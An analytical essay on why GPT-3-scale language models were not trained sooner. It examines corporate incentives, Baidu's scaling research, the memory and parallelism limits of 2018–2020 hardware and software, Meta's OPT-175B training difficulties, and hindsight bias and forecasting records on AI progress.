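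A commenter on Jones's post suggested something closer to the second possibility. The commenter was not sure what Google would do with GPT-3, since it would probably cost far more to run than whatever Gmail used to predict text, and the extra accuracy might not be worth much. Somebody senior enough to approve $15 million would have had to believe in a large market. A manager could doubt that customers would want the product while accepting every scaling law that OpenAI had published.

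Gwern's account is hardest to reconcile with his own expectations. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him, because the results of T5, Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG and others had made him think that the gains were already tailing off and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. If a committed follower of scaling research could be pessimistic about the next step given the public evidence of early 2020, Google's managers could have reached the same view without being closed-minded.

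After GPT-3, labs that had doubted scaling changed course at different speeds. Two years later, Gwern judged that DeepMind had moved towards scaling fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. He was puzzled by Facebook's lab, which kept buying hardware while its best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, continued to scoff at the idea. DeepMind's shift is good evidence that its doubts had affected its decisions, since it already had the chips in May 2020 and GPT-3 mainly gave it new information. The shift is weaker evidence that those doubts were a mistake, because a reasonable sceptic would also change course after a rival ran the experiment and published the result.

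### Profits that rivals could compete away

A company might have believed in scaling but declined to fund it because it expected competition from rivals with similar models to eliminate the profit. Jones had raised this possibility and considered it a minor obstacle.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, by Gwern, noted that by May 2022 several organisations had trained their own versions of GPT-3 and Facebook was giving one away. But copying was slow and expensive. Rivals knew roughly what to build, but each had to pay for its own training run because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without releasing its parameters. In *Import AI 279*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2022) described the difficulties of BigScience, a group trying to train an open model of GPT-3's scale on a public supercomputer. Twenty months after GPT-3, the group was still working on a model with 104 billion parameters. Clark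 called such training an "artisanal science" that relied on hard-won rules of thumb. OpenAI's lead lasted long enough to be valuable, though nobody could have known in advance how long it would last.

This worry should have counted more for bigger projects. One reply to Jones's post argued that even someone who gave scaling a 30% chance of failing to pay off would be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70%. At those odds, a company breaks even if success brings in about $1.43 billion. That is a small share of the value of a technology worth trillions, but the company has to collect it itself, and most of the value could go to customers if five rivals sell similar products.

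Jones named no company that had decided against a large model for fear of thin profits, so the case for this explanation is theoretical. The timing also counts against it, because that fear should have grown as more companies trained large models in 2021 and 2022, yet training runs got bigger. Companies with existing products to defend may have worried more about falling behind than about low profits.

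### Rewards for new methods

Researchers had their own reasons to avoid scale. Inventing a method gives a researcher something new to publish, even if the method is soon forgotten, while making a known network larger may bring little credit even if it gives a better result. Ng remembers that in about 2008 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advised him to concentrate on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling.

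The attitude lasted long after 2008. Gwern recalls that researchers received the GPT-3 paper with "much scoffing" and that most considered it a disappointing result for such a huge model. Two years later, he wrote, people were dismissing the same results as obvious, because anyone could do better by enlarging everything, which was "just" engineering. He listed work that scaling had made pointless, including automated searches for better network designs, which he now thought had wasted compute that would have been better used to train a larger standard model.

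Gwern was an advocate paraphrasing his opponents, and he did not measure how common these views were. The GPT-3 paper, a counterexample in his own account, won a best paper award within months. Career incentives also do more to explain who proposes a project than who approves it. A chief executive who wanted a giant language model could have ordered one, whatever the researchers hoped to publish. Such incentives would have mattered most in laboratories where scientists chose their own projects. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that fits this. He thought scarcity gave his company an advantage over rivals with more compute by keeping it "small and focused".

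### Waiting for cheaper chips

Delaying a training run can also make financial sense. Ryan Carey estimated that the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, a company saves between 17% and 44% of the cost of a run by waiting one year. The table applies these savings to a run of GPT-3's size and to one 100 times larger, starting from Jones's figure of $5 million for GPT-3.

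| Run | Cost now | Saving from a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size | $5 million | $0.9–2.2 million |
| 100 times larger | $500 million | $90–220 million |

A company with billions in cash would not give up a year's lead in a promising technology to save $2 million, but it might to save $200 million, especially when nobody knows whether the model will sell. Improving methods were another reason to wait. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, trained on far more text with about the same compute, outperformed Gopher. A company that rushed out a giant model in 2021 was therefore likely to use too many parameters and too little training text.

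Waiting for cheaper compute is a reasonable explanation for the gap between GPT-3 and models ten times larger, but a poor one for why no other company had published a model like GPT-3 by May 2020. DeepMind trained Gopher on a generation of TPUs that Google had announced in 2018, so it had not been waiting for better chips to match GPT-3. Google trained PaLM on the next generation, as a company waiting for cheaper compute would. Supply mattered as well as price. In May 2022 Gwern described a continuing shortage of GPUs, with many researchers unable to get the newer chips and V100s still in heavy use. He expected the large orders placed by Google and Facebook to start producing results over the next two years.

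### Why Baidu did not follow its own result

Explanations based on ignorance are hardest to apply to Baidu, because its own researchers had measured the gains from scale. Several of those researchers have since described what happened.

Greg Diamos, who led the work, tells the story in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), a podcast. Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley had the job of improving voice search with deep learning. One of the team, a materials scientist named Jesse Engel, varied the settings of the speech system one after another and produced a plot in which accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the network and the hours of audio. Diamos then took over a group of about 40 people and chose this as the most interesting thing to pursue. They spent about a year trying to break the pattern, on images, on other speech systems and on language models, and could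 not. He says they understood what it implied, and that Amodei, who had worked in the group, "really got it". (Diamos dates the resulting paper to 2016. It appeared in December 2017.)

Amodei remembers being less sure. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he noticed the effect at Baidu without measuring it precisely, and thought it might be peculiar to speech. He became convinced only about three years later, when he saw another laboratory's results with GPT-1, because language offered trillions of words to train on.

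Dario Amodei and Andrew Ng had both left Baidu by the time its 2017 scaling paper came out, Ng in March of that year. Amodei told a16z, a venture capital firm, that he then spent a year at Google Brain and about five at OpenAI, where he guided the scaling-law work. Joel Hestness, the paper's first author, later moved to the chip company Cerebras, according to TWIML's *Joel Hestness*. Kenneth Arrow had warned that employees carry information from firm to firm, and Amodei, the employee who took the idea furthest, did so at a competitor.

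Those who stayed kept arguing for scale. In a conference talk, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, Hestness (2018) illustrated the argument with the laboratory's work on speech recognition, speech generation and language. In 2019 Diamos, still at Baidu, gave a talk called *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters* about why deep learning improves predictably with more data and faster computers.

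The laboratory therefore had the belief that Gwern found missing at Google, but it still worked mainly on speech. This may be because, as Diamos recalls, its speech system used language models "basically as a spell check" to correct transcripts, which did not require a model with 175 billion parameters. Baidu's own measurements also favoured spending on audio, because they showed language models gaining the least from extra data.

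None of these accounts describes Baidu rejecting a proposal for a giant language model, and perhaps nobody made one. Gwern suggested more broadly that Chinese AI companies had so much money available for surveillance and online shopping that they neglected everything else. He was judging from outside and acknowledged the language barrier, and Baidu's work on speech recognition was neither surveillance nor online shopping. Baidu's case fits better with the explanation that it applied scaling to its existing products.

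Baidu later returned to language. By January 2022 it had ERNIE 3.0, a large language model that Clark reported on because it could draw on an outside store of knowledge. Fortune (2025) dates the launch of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, to March 2023, more than five years after its scaling paper and a few months after ChatGPT.

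## Whether much larger language models could have been trained earlier

A company that spent millions of dollars acting on Baidu's scaling results in early 2018 would still have had to work out how to train a giant network. GPT-3 was far too large to fit on one chip, and nobody had yet published an efficient way to split a network of that size across many chips. More money might have produced a better model two years early, or it might have paid for thousands of chips that sat idle waiting for data from one another.

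### The memory problem

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 350 GB, while the largest GPU of 2018, a version of Nvidia's V100, had 32 GB of memory.

Training takes much more memory than storing the finished model. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes for each parameter during training. The parameter and its gradient, which shows which way to change it, take 2 bytes each. Adam, the usual method for making the changes, needs a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, at 4 bytes each. The program also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the parameter, because very small changes would be lost to rounding in the 2-byte version.

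| Parameters | Model alone | All 16 bytes | 32 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 3 GB | 24 GB | 1 |
| 11 billion (T5's size) | 22 GB | 176 GB | 6 |
| 40 billion | 80 GB | 640 GB | 20 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 350 GB | 2,800 GB | 88 |

These figures leave out the results that each layer computes, which the program needs again to calculate the gradients. For GPT-2, with 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens at a time, those results take about 60 GB. The program can discard most of them and recompute them later, which cuts this to 8 GB but adds a third more calculation. Even then, the results take about 60 GB for a model with 100 billion parameters and the same amount of text. Some free memory is also unusable because it is scattered in small pieces, and Rajbhandari and colleagues saw programs run out with over 30% of memory still free.

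### Dividing the work among chips

The simplest method, data parallelism, gives every chip a full copy of the model and different text to work on. After each step the chips exchange gradients, average them and make the same update. This speeds up training but saves no memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that on 32 GB chips it ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2.

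A larger model has to be split across chips, and one way is to divide each layer. A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a large grid of parameters. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the grid's columns, each produces an eighth of the answer. The next multiplication uses a grid divided by rows, so each chip can start from the piece it already has, and the chips then add up their partial results. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, arranged a Transformer this way so that each layer needs only four exchanges between chips, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

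Even with four exchanges per layer, chips in different servers would spend most of their time waiting for data. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 that has 96 layers and represents each token by 12,288 numbers. Each exchange therefore moves about 25 kilobytes per token, and the 384 exchanges in a full pass move about 9.4 megabytes. If 96 V100s share the arithmetic at 38 trillion operations a second each, they need about 0.29 milliseconds per token. Moving the data takes at least 0.75 milliseconds over a 100-gigabit network link between servers, but about 0.06 milliseconds over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections within a server.

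Rajbhandari and colleagues found the same effect when they ran a model with 40 billion parameters on Megatron-LM across two servers with 16 V100s each. Each chip ran at about 5 trillion operations a second, under 5% of its peak. Shoeybi and colleagues had reached 39 trillion on a single chip.

The other way to split a model is by layers, so that the first chip holds the first few layers, the second the next few, and so on. In the simplest version, only one chip works at a time. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) cuts each batch into small pieces and sends them through the chips one after another, as on an assembly line. With *K* chips and *M* pieces, the chips are idle for about (*K* − 1) / (*M* + *K* − 1) of the time. Eight chips are idle seven-eighths of the time with one undivided batch, but only 18% of the time with 32 pieces. In tests, going from two chips to eight made a Transformer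 run 3.5 times as fast on Google's TPUs and 3.3 times as fast on GPUs without fast links. Slow links are enough because each chip passes on only the output of its last layer.

Dividing the stack alone could not have handled GPT-3. Each of its 96 layers has about 1.8 billion parameters, which take up 29 GB at 16 bytes each and would nearly fill a 32 GB chip before any calculation. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper describes dividing both the stack and the individual layers. In one plausible arrangement, the 16 chips of a server would share each layer and eight such servers would share the stack. Each copy of the model would then use 128 chips, and a cluster of 2,500 chips could run about 19 copies at once.

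*ZeRO* instead reduces the duplication in data parallelism, where every chip stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. Dividing Adam's 12 bytes among the chips leaves each with 4 bytes per parameter plus a small share of the rest. Dividing the gradients too reduces the 4 bytes to 2. Dividing the parameters as well removes almost all the duplication but increases traffic between chips by 50%. The Microsoft team had built the first two stages by May 2020 and combined them with layer division inside each server to run a model with 170 billion parameters efficiently. On 400 V100s, such a model would fill about 27 GB of each chip's 32 GB, so it was close to the largest that version could hold.

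### When the tools arrived

The first two tools came out in 2017, before the 32 GB chips. Google published the Transformer in June. Earlier language networks read a passage one token at a time, so each step had to wait for the previous one. A Transformer processes the whole passage together during training, so many chips can work in parallel. It set a new record for English–German translation after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs.

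In October 2017, *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed that networks could be trained with most of their arithmetic in 16 bits instead of 32. Values smaller in magnitude than about 2^−24 become zero in 16 bits, so the Baidu and Nvidia researchers kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters. They also multiplied the loss by a constant, which enlarges all the gradients by the same factor, and divided the gradients by that constant before the update. Without the 32-bit copy, a Mandarin speech network had an 80% relative loss of accuracy. Without the multiplication, a language model's training diverged after 300,000 steps.

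The method roughly halved memory use in Narang and colleagues' tests and ran some operations two to six times as fast on V100s. For a giant model trained with Adam, it saves time and the memory that holds the layers' outputs. It doesn't reduce the 16 bytes stored per parameter, because ordinary 32-bit training also stores four numbers of 4 bytes each. The largest network tested had 215 million parameters, less than a seven-hundredth as many as GPT-3, so a funder reading the paper in 2018 had no proof that the method would work at that size.

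| Date | Tool | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Translation record in 3.5 days on eight GPUs |
| October 2017 | Mixed precision | Memory about halved; some operations 2–6 times as fast |
| November 2018 | GPipe | Room for 83.9 billion parameters on 128 TPU cores; 6 billion trained by July 2019 |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s, at 76% of the ideal speed-up |
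| October 2019 | ZeRO | By May 2020, 170 billion parameters, with a tenfold gain in speed at 100 billion |

Huang and colleagues used GPipe to show that a Transformer with 83.9 billion parameters, made by stacking 1,663 fairly thin layers, fitted into memory, but they did not report training it. They did train a translation model with 6 billion parameters, four times the size of GPT-2.

The hardware was ready earlier than the software. In 2018 Nvidia began selling the DGX-2, a server with 16 V100 GPUs joined by fast links. The US government's Summit supercomputer, which opened that June, had more than 27,000 V100s with 16 GB each. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and in May 2020 it announced that it had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 GPUs and a 400-gigabit network connection for each GPU server. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in part of a Microsoft cluster. Google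 had its own TPUs, including the 2018 generation that DeepMind later used to train Gopher.

### What money would have bought without the tools

Extra chips could have made up for some of the missing software. At 5 trillion operations a second per chip, the speed of Megatron-LM across two servers, GPT-3 needs about 728,000 chip-days. That would take a cluster of 2,500 V100s nearly ten months and cost about $43 million at the ordinary rental price of $2.48 an hour per chip, which Google could have afforded. The real speed would probably have been lower, because a model of GPT-3's size needs at least six DGX-2 servers. At ZeRO's 38 trillion operations a second per chip, the same run takes 38 days and costs under $6 million.

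Spending more on a larger model could also have produced a worse one. Shoeybi and colleagues found that BERT's results deteriorated when they enlarged it by the published recipe. They fixed this by moving layer normalisation, a step that keeps the values passed between layers in a steady range. GPT-2 already had this step in a safer place, but a funder in early 2019 might well have chosen to enlarge BERT, which came out in October 2018 and was Google's best-known language model.

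Researchers can find this kind of failure cheaply at moderate size, and Shoeybi and colleagues found it with models of a few billion parameters or fewer. Other failures appear only at full size, and the best public record of those is Meta's.

### The OPT-175B logbook

In late 2021, Meta gave five engineers three months and about 1,000 of Nvidia's newer A100 GPUs to copy GPT-3. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes on a talk about the project by Susan Zhang, one of its leaders. The engineers had calculated that training would take 33 days, which left about two months for preparation.

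The engineers spent the first month on roughly ten false starts. They began with settings from another Meta project, moved towards those OpenAI had published for GPT-3, and often went back to the earlier ones. One problem came from faulty code for dividing layers among chips. The engineers launched the eleventh attempt with their best guesses and kept adjusting it as it ran. A smaller model, with 66 billion parameters, was even less stable. According to Teague, the hardest faults were those that appeared only at large scale, because the engineers could rarely reproduce them in a small run.

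Several times the loss suddenly rose instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues could usually recover by restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. The warning sign was often that the multiplier used in mixed-precision training fell to zero. They also tried replacing Adam with a simpler update rule, but progress stalled and they switched back. The team had overlooked another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which covers the same range of sizes as 32-bit numbers and so avoids much of this trouble.

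Hardware also failed. In data parallelism every chip waits for all the others, so one dead GPU stops the whole job. Zhang and colleagues, who trained OPT-175B over two months, reported at least 35 manual restarts, estimated more than 70 automatic ones, and took more than 100 machines out of service during the run. *OPT-175B*, a reference page based on the 114-page logbook Meta released, dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and estimates that the chips did useful work for only 52% to 59% of that time.

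The $1.98 million in Meta's log covers only the 33 days of useful training. Holding the cluster for the full 56 to 63 days would have cost $3.4 million to $3.8 million. Problems on this scale nearly double the cost of a run, but five people still finished this one.

Failure rates in other projects suggest that Meta's cluster was unusually unreliable. The 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* collects several of these rates, including one for BLOOM, the 176-billion-parameter open model that BigScience released in 2022.

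| Run | Chips | Reported interruptions | Chip-days per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021 | 992 | At least 105 in two months | About 570 |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 1,300–2,700 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | About 1,900 |

GPT-3 needed about 83,000 chip-days on V100s. At these rates, a company attempting it should have expected between 30 and 150 interruptions. How much they matter depends on how quickly the team recovers. In *LLM360 K2* (2025), the team training a 65-billion-parameter model kept four spare machines alongside the 60 in use, swapped one in after each failure and resumed from the latest saved copy. Meta trained Llama 3 on sixteen times as many chips as OPT and still kept the share of useful time above 90%, according to DatacenterDynamics in *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Individual chips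 had not become much more reliable since BLOOM, so most of that improvement must have come from better handling of failures.

### The earliest feasible date

On a strict reading, a GPT-3-sized run was feasible only once someone had publicly shown that the methods worked at about that size. That happened in May 2020, when Rajbhandari and colleagues reported their 170-billion-parameter model and planned to release the code. GPT-3 came out the same month. On this reading, nobody could have trained such a model sooner, and even a company that started at once and worked as quickly as Meta would have finished in late summer.

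But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 before May 2020, without waiting for someone else to demonstrate it first. The strict reading gives the date by which a cautious outsider could have followed, so it doesn't show how early a determined team could have trained such a model.

On generous assumptions, a team that had the money and wrote its own software could have started in January 2018. The Transformer, mixed precision and Baidu's scaling paper had all been published by then, and the 32 GB V100 was about to go on sale. Megatron-LM appeared seven months after GPT-2 and ZeRO eight months after it, which suggests that a good team needed about eight months to write tools of this kind, so the software would have been ready in September 2018. A trial run with about 10 billion parameters, and time to learn from it, would have taken another three months. The full run would have taken three more, assuming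 false starts at Meta's rate. The model would then have been ready around March 2019, about fourteen months before GPT-3.

Each step of that schedule could have slipped. The team would have lacked GPT-2's example and GPT-3's published settings, and Meta's engineers struggled even though they had GPT-3's settings. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports that experiments can use ten times as much compute as the final run. A pioneer would probably need more experiments than an imitator. Skipping the 10-billion-parameter trial might save three months, but a commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* suggested that developers may learn how to train one size of model only by training the size below it. An engineer quoted in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* similarly said that new kinds of failure keep appearing at each scale. The second half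 of 2019 is a more realistic date for a well-funded team, and spring 2019 is about the earliest that the hardware and the state of knowledge allowed.

Earlier training is more plausible for a model of about 10 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 160 GB of memory, so it fits in one DGX-2 with room for activations. Its developers have to split layers only within a server, over fast links, and can then use ordinary data parallelism across servers. Google published Mesh-TensorFlow, a general tool for splitting layers, in 2018, and T5 used it the following year. A model the size of T5 was therefore feasible by the end of 2018, nearly a year before Google released one. It would have been about seven times as large as GPT-2, which was still unpublished.

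Before mid-2017, a big budget would have bought much less because the Transformer did not yet exist. A developer would have had to enlarge the older networks that read one token at a time. This was possible, but the extra chips would have been harder to use fully.

### Whether the missing software was itself underinvestment

If the tools were the bottleneck, a supporter of the underinvestment claim can reply that somebody should have paid for them, since they were cheap to develop. Shoeybi and colleagues wrote that their method took only "a few targeted modifications" to existing Transformer code, with no new compiler. Their paper has six authors, and the one on ZeRO has four. At the pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, six people cost about $2 million a year, less than half the rental price of the chips for GPT-3. Both tools could run on chips that existed in 2018. The quick response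 to GPT-2 also supports this reply, because it suggests that the tools could have been built earlier if someone had wanted them.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* studied how other developers came to build models like GPT-3. It ranked access to compute as the main obstacle and engineering expertise as the second. DeepMind and Google had both, and the report concluded that they seemed to be held back by a lack of insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale.

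There are two good objections. The first is that the tools look cheaper to build in retrospect than they did at the time. In 2018 Huang and colleagues, who had just built one at Google, called efficient methods for dividing a model "extremely hard to design and implement" and noted that most of them suited only one kind of network. Nvidia's Megatron-LM is simple because it exploits the structure of the Transformer. A manager in early 2018 could not be sure that the Transformer, then less than a year old, would still be the standard design when the software was finished. The second objection is that the subject was not neglected, since Google was also funding this kind of research through GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow. Both projects aimed to support many kinds of network, which made their task harder than Nvidia's.

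The other objection is that training large models takes knowledge that no one can write down in advance. Gwern, who thought rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily in principle, added in the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?* that one should never underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" involved. Meta's engineers had the tools, the published recipe and proof that it worked, but still needed about ten attempts to get started. A company can gain that experience only through runs that go wrong. Jones made a related point about going far beyond GPT-3, which was that connecting 500,000 V100s was a different challenge from connecting 500. He expected that new algorithms could solve it, but thought testing them might take longer than a few months.

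These objections explain a delay of months better than a delay of years. By the end of 2018, GPT-1 and BERT had both used the Transformer, which removed most of the uncertainty about it, and false starts at 10 billion parameters cost a small fraction of what they cost at 175 billion. The reply therefore holds for 2018 and 2019, provided that a larger model was worth having, but not for earlier years. It also implies that the missing investment was in software and trial runs. A company with $5 million for language models in January 2018 could not have trained GPT-3, but $2 million would have paid six engineers for a year to write the software, and the rest would have covered many trial runs.

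## Judging the returns without hindsight

In 2018, a company with $5 million could have paid for six engineers and a series of trial language models. Whether it should have done so depends on how much the results seemed likely to be worth at the time. Anyone who has since used ChatGPT will find that hard to judge fairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been likely all along once we know it happened.

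### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

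Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The reported outcome seemed likelier in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

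In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not. They still rated its probability 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed how uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. People who know an outcome therefore tend to overestimate how well they or others would have foreseen it.

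An error of this size could change the verdict on a research budget. Suppose a well-informed person in 2018 would have given a large language model a 10% chance of paying off. If hindsight doubles the odds, that estimate rises to 18%. The toy project described earlier cost 5 and returned 30 to its funder if it succeeded, so it needed a 17% chance of success to break even. With those figures, hindsight alone would make a bad bet look like a good one.

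Hindsight also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read that the British won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after several defeats. Similarly, Baidu's 2017 scaling paper now looks like an obvious signal to build large language models, although its figures showed language gaining least from extra data.

Later tests of the bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a replication database, lists three repeats of Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, and the other two found none. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes in his newsletter, concluded that researchers have overestimated how general the bias is. So the doubling of the odds is only a rough guide to how far a modern reader might be misled. Some revision of an estimate is also legitimate, because an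 outcome can teach people something about the odds.

### Going back to a date

A judge can reduce the distortion by following four rules.

1. Fix the date of the decision. A budget set in December 2017 and one set in June 2020 rested on very different evidence.

2. List only what the public could read by then. A company's private results count only when judging that company.

3. Collect forecasts that people wrote down at the time, since memories are unreliable. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that they believed had happened.

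4. Include comparable bets that failed. Without them, the success rate looks far better than it was.

### December 2017

By the end of 2017 a funder could read about the Transformer, mixed-precision training and Baidu's scaling measurements. GPT-1 was still six months away.

The best-known forecast came from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in May 2017. The 352 respondents expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049. They evidently did not think competent machine writing was far-fetched. But the dates did not depend on any particular method, so they supported language research in general more than giant networks.

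On this evidence, a company in December 2017 had reason to spend a few million dollars on software and trial runs. A $5 million project would break even on average with a 0.5% chance of earning $1 billion. The case for a much larger budget was poor, and spending a billion dollars on language models would have been reckless, because nobody had published a way to train a model of GPT-3's size and Baidu's results pointed towards speech and images.

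### June 2020

The evidence was much stronger by June 2020. GPT-2 had impressed many people with its writing in February 2019, and OpenAI had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws, and GPT-3 had just extended the trend to a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

GPT-3 got less attention at first than GPT-2 had. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, OpenAI announced it without a blog post or publicity, and the public took notice only after OpenAI let some people try the model. Gwern thought standard tests had missed the improvement, because he saw nothing in GPT-3's scores on common language benchmarks that would lead a reader to expect its jokes and poems. If he was right, a manager who read only the tables in the GPT-3 paper would have understood the model less well than someone who spent an afternoon using it.

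Those tables could support a projection, however, and Lukas Finnveden made one later in 2020 in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. The GPT-3 paper gave test scores for eight models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero and the best achievable result as one. He plotted the scores against each model's loss, fitted curves and extended them to lower losses. He then used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss. His main inputs were public by the end of May, so a company could have made a similar projection in June.

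Most categories improved steadily and at similar rates, and GPT-3's scores were in line with those of the smaller models. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, which he priced at about $1 billion. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough. He thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would probably be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better methods and five to ten years of falling hardware prices might reduce that to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

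Finnveden expected that a model with near-perfect scores could automate customer service, much of a personal assistant's job and routine research help, although companies might take years to adopt it. He stressed that such projections become much less reliable the further they extend.

In his first check, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), he added the results of Google's PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and found that its average score was on his trend. Scores on reading and common-sense reasoning matched the projection, while those on question answering and sentence completion fell below it. He had expected two years of better methods to put PaLM above the line, so he found the result slightly disappointing. A careful reader of the GPT-3 paper could therefore have made a fairly accurate forecast of average scores for a model several times larger.

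### Which abilities would appear

A funder still cannot tell from an average test score what a model will be able to do for customers. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) described a paradox in which developers of models such as GPT-3 and Gopher can predict a model's loss across a broad range of text, but not its specific abilities and outputs. They argue that predictable improvement encourages companies to build larger models, while unpredictable abilities and outputs make it hard to know what will happen when companies release them.

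GPT-3's results contain both patterns. Finnveden found that scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words did not improve at all among the smaller models and then rose very quickly. He thought these were narrow tasks with a trick that a model could apply reliably once it had learned it. Arithmetic also had more tests than any other category, so it made OpenAI's overall average appear to accelerate. When Finnveden weighted every category equally, most of the acceleration disappeared.

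*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists many abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could predict by extending the smaller models' results. It calls these abilities emergent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that most of the apparent jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became gradual improvements.

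Scoring can create a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column could rise steadily as models grow, while the second stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. Researchers who track the first column will see progress before it appears in the second.

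This helps a funder only in part, because customers pay for fully correct answers (the second column). A program that gets 80% of the tokens in a calculation right is useless as a calculator. The funder would have to choose the task in advance, measure it in the right way on small models, and know how accurate a model must be before anyone will buy it. Some of GPT-3's most valued uses, such as writing computer code, were not among the tests in its paper. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the measurements, a funder in 2020 could not have worked out from the scaling curves which products would follow.

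### How forecasters did after GPT-3

Contests that began in 2021 show how hard this kind of prediction was, even with more evidence. That August, forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for small prizes by predicting the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June 2022 on four tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

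| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters considered 90% likely. The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts closed. The previous best score was about 7%, so one day earlier the forecast would have looked too high. The prizes worked out to about $20 per person for each question, which may have discouraged careful work. But a team of experienced forecasters, paid about $2,500 for a similar question, also expected much slower progress on MATH.

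Some forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023, and both results fell well within its expected range. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated the MMLU score by a wide margin.

A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in predicting world events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that later occurred.

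| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 60 times as much as the machines actually did. Across all settled questions, individual participants did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

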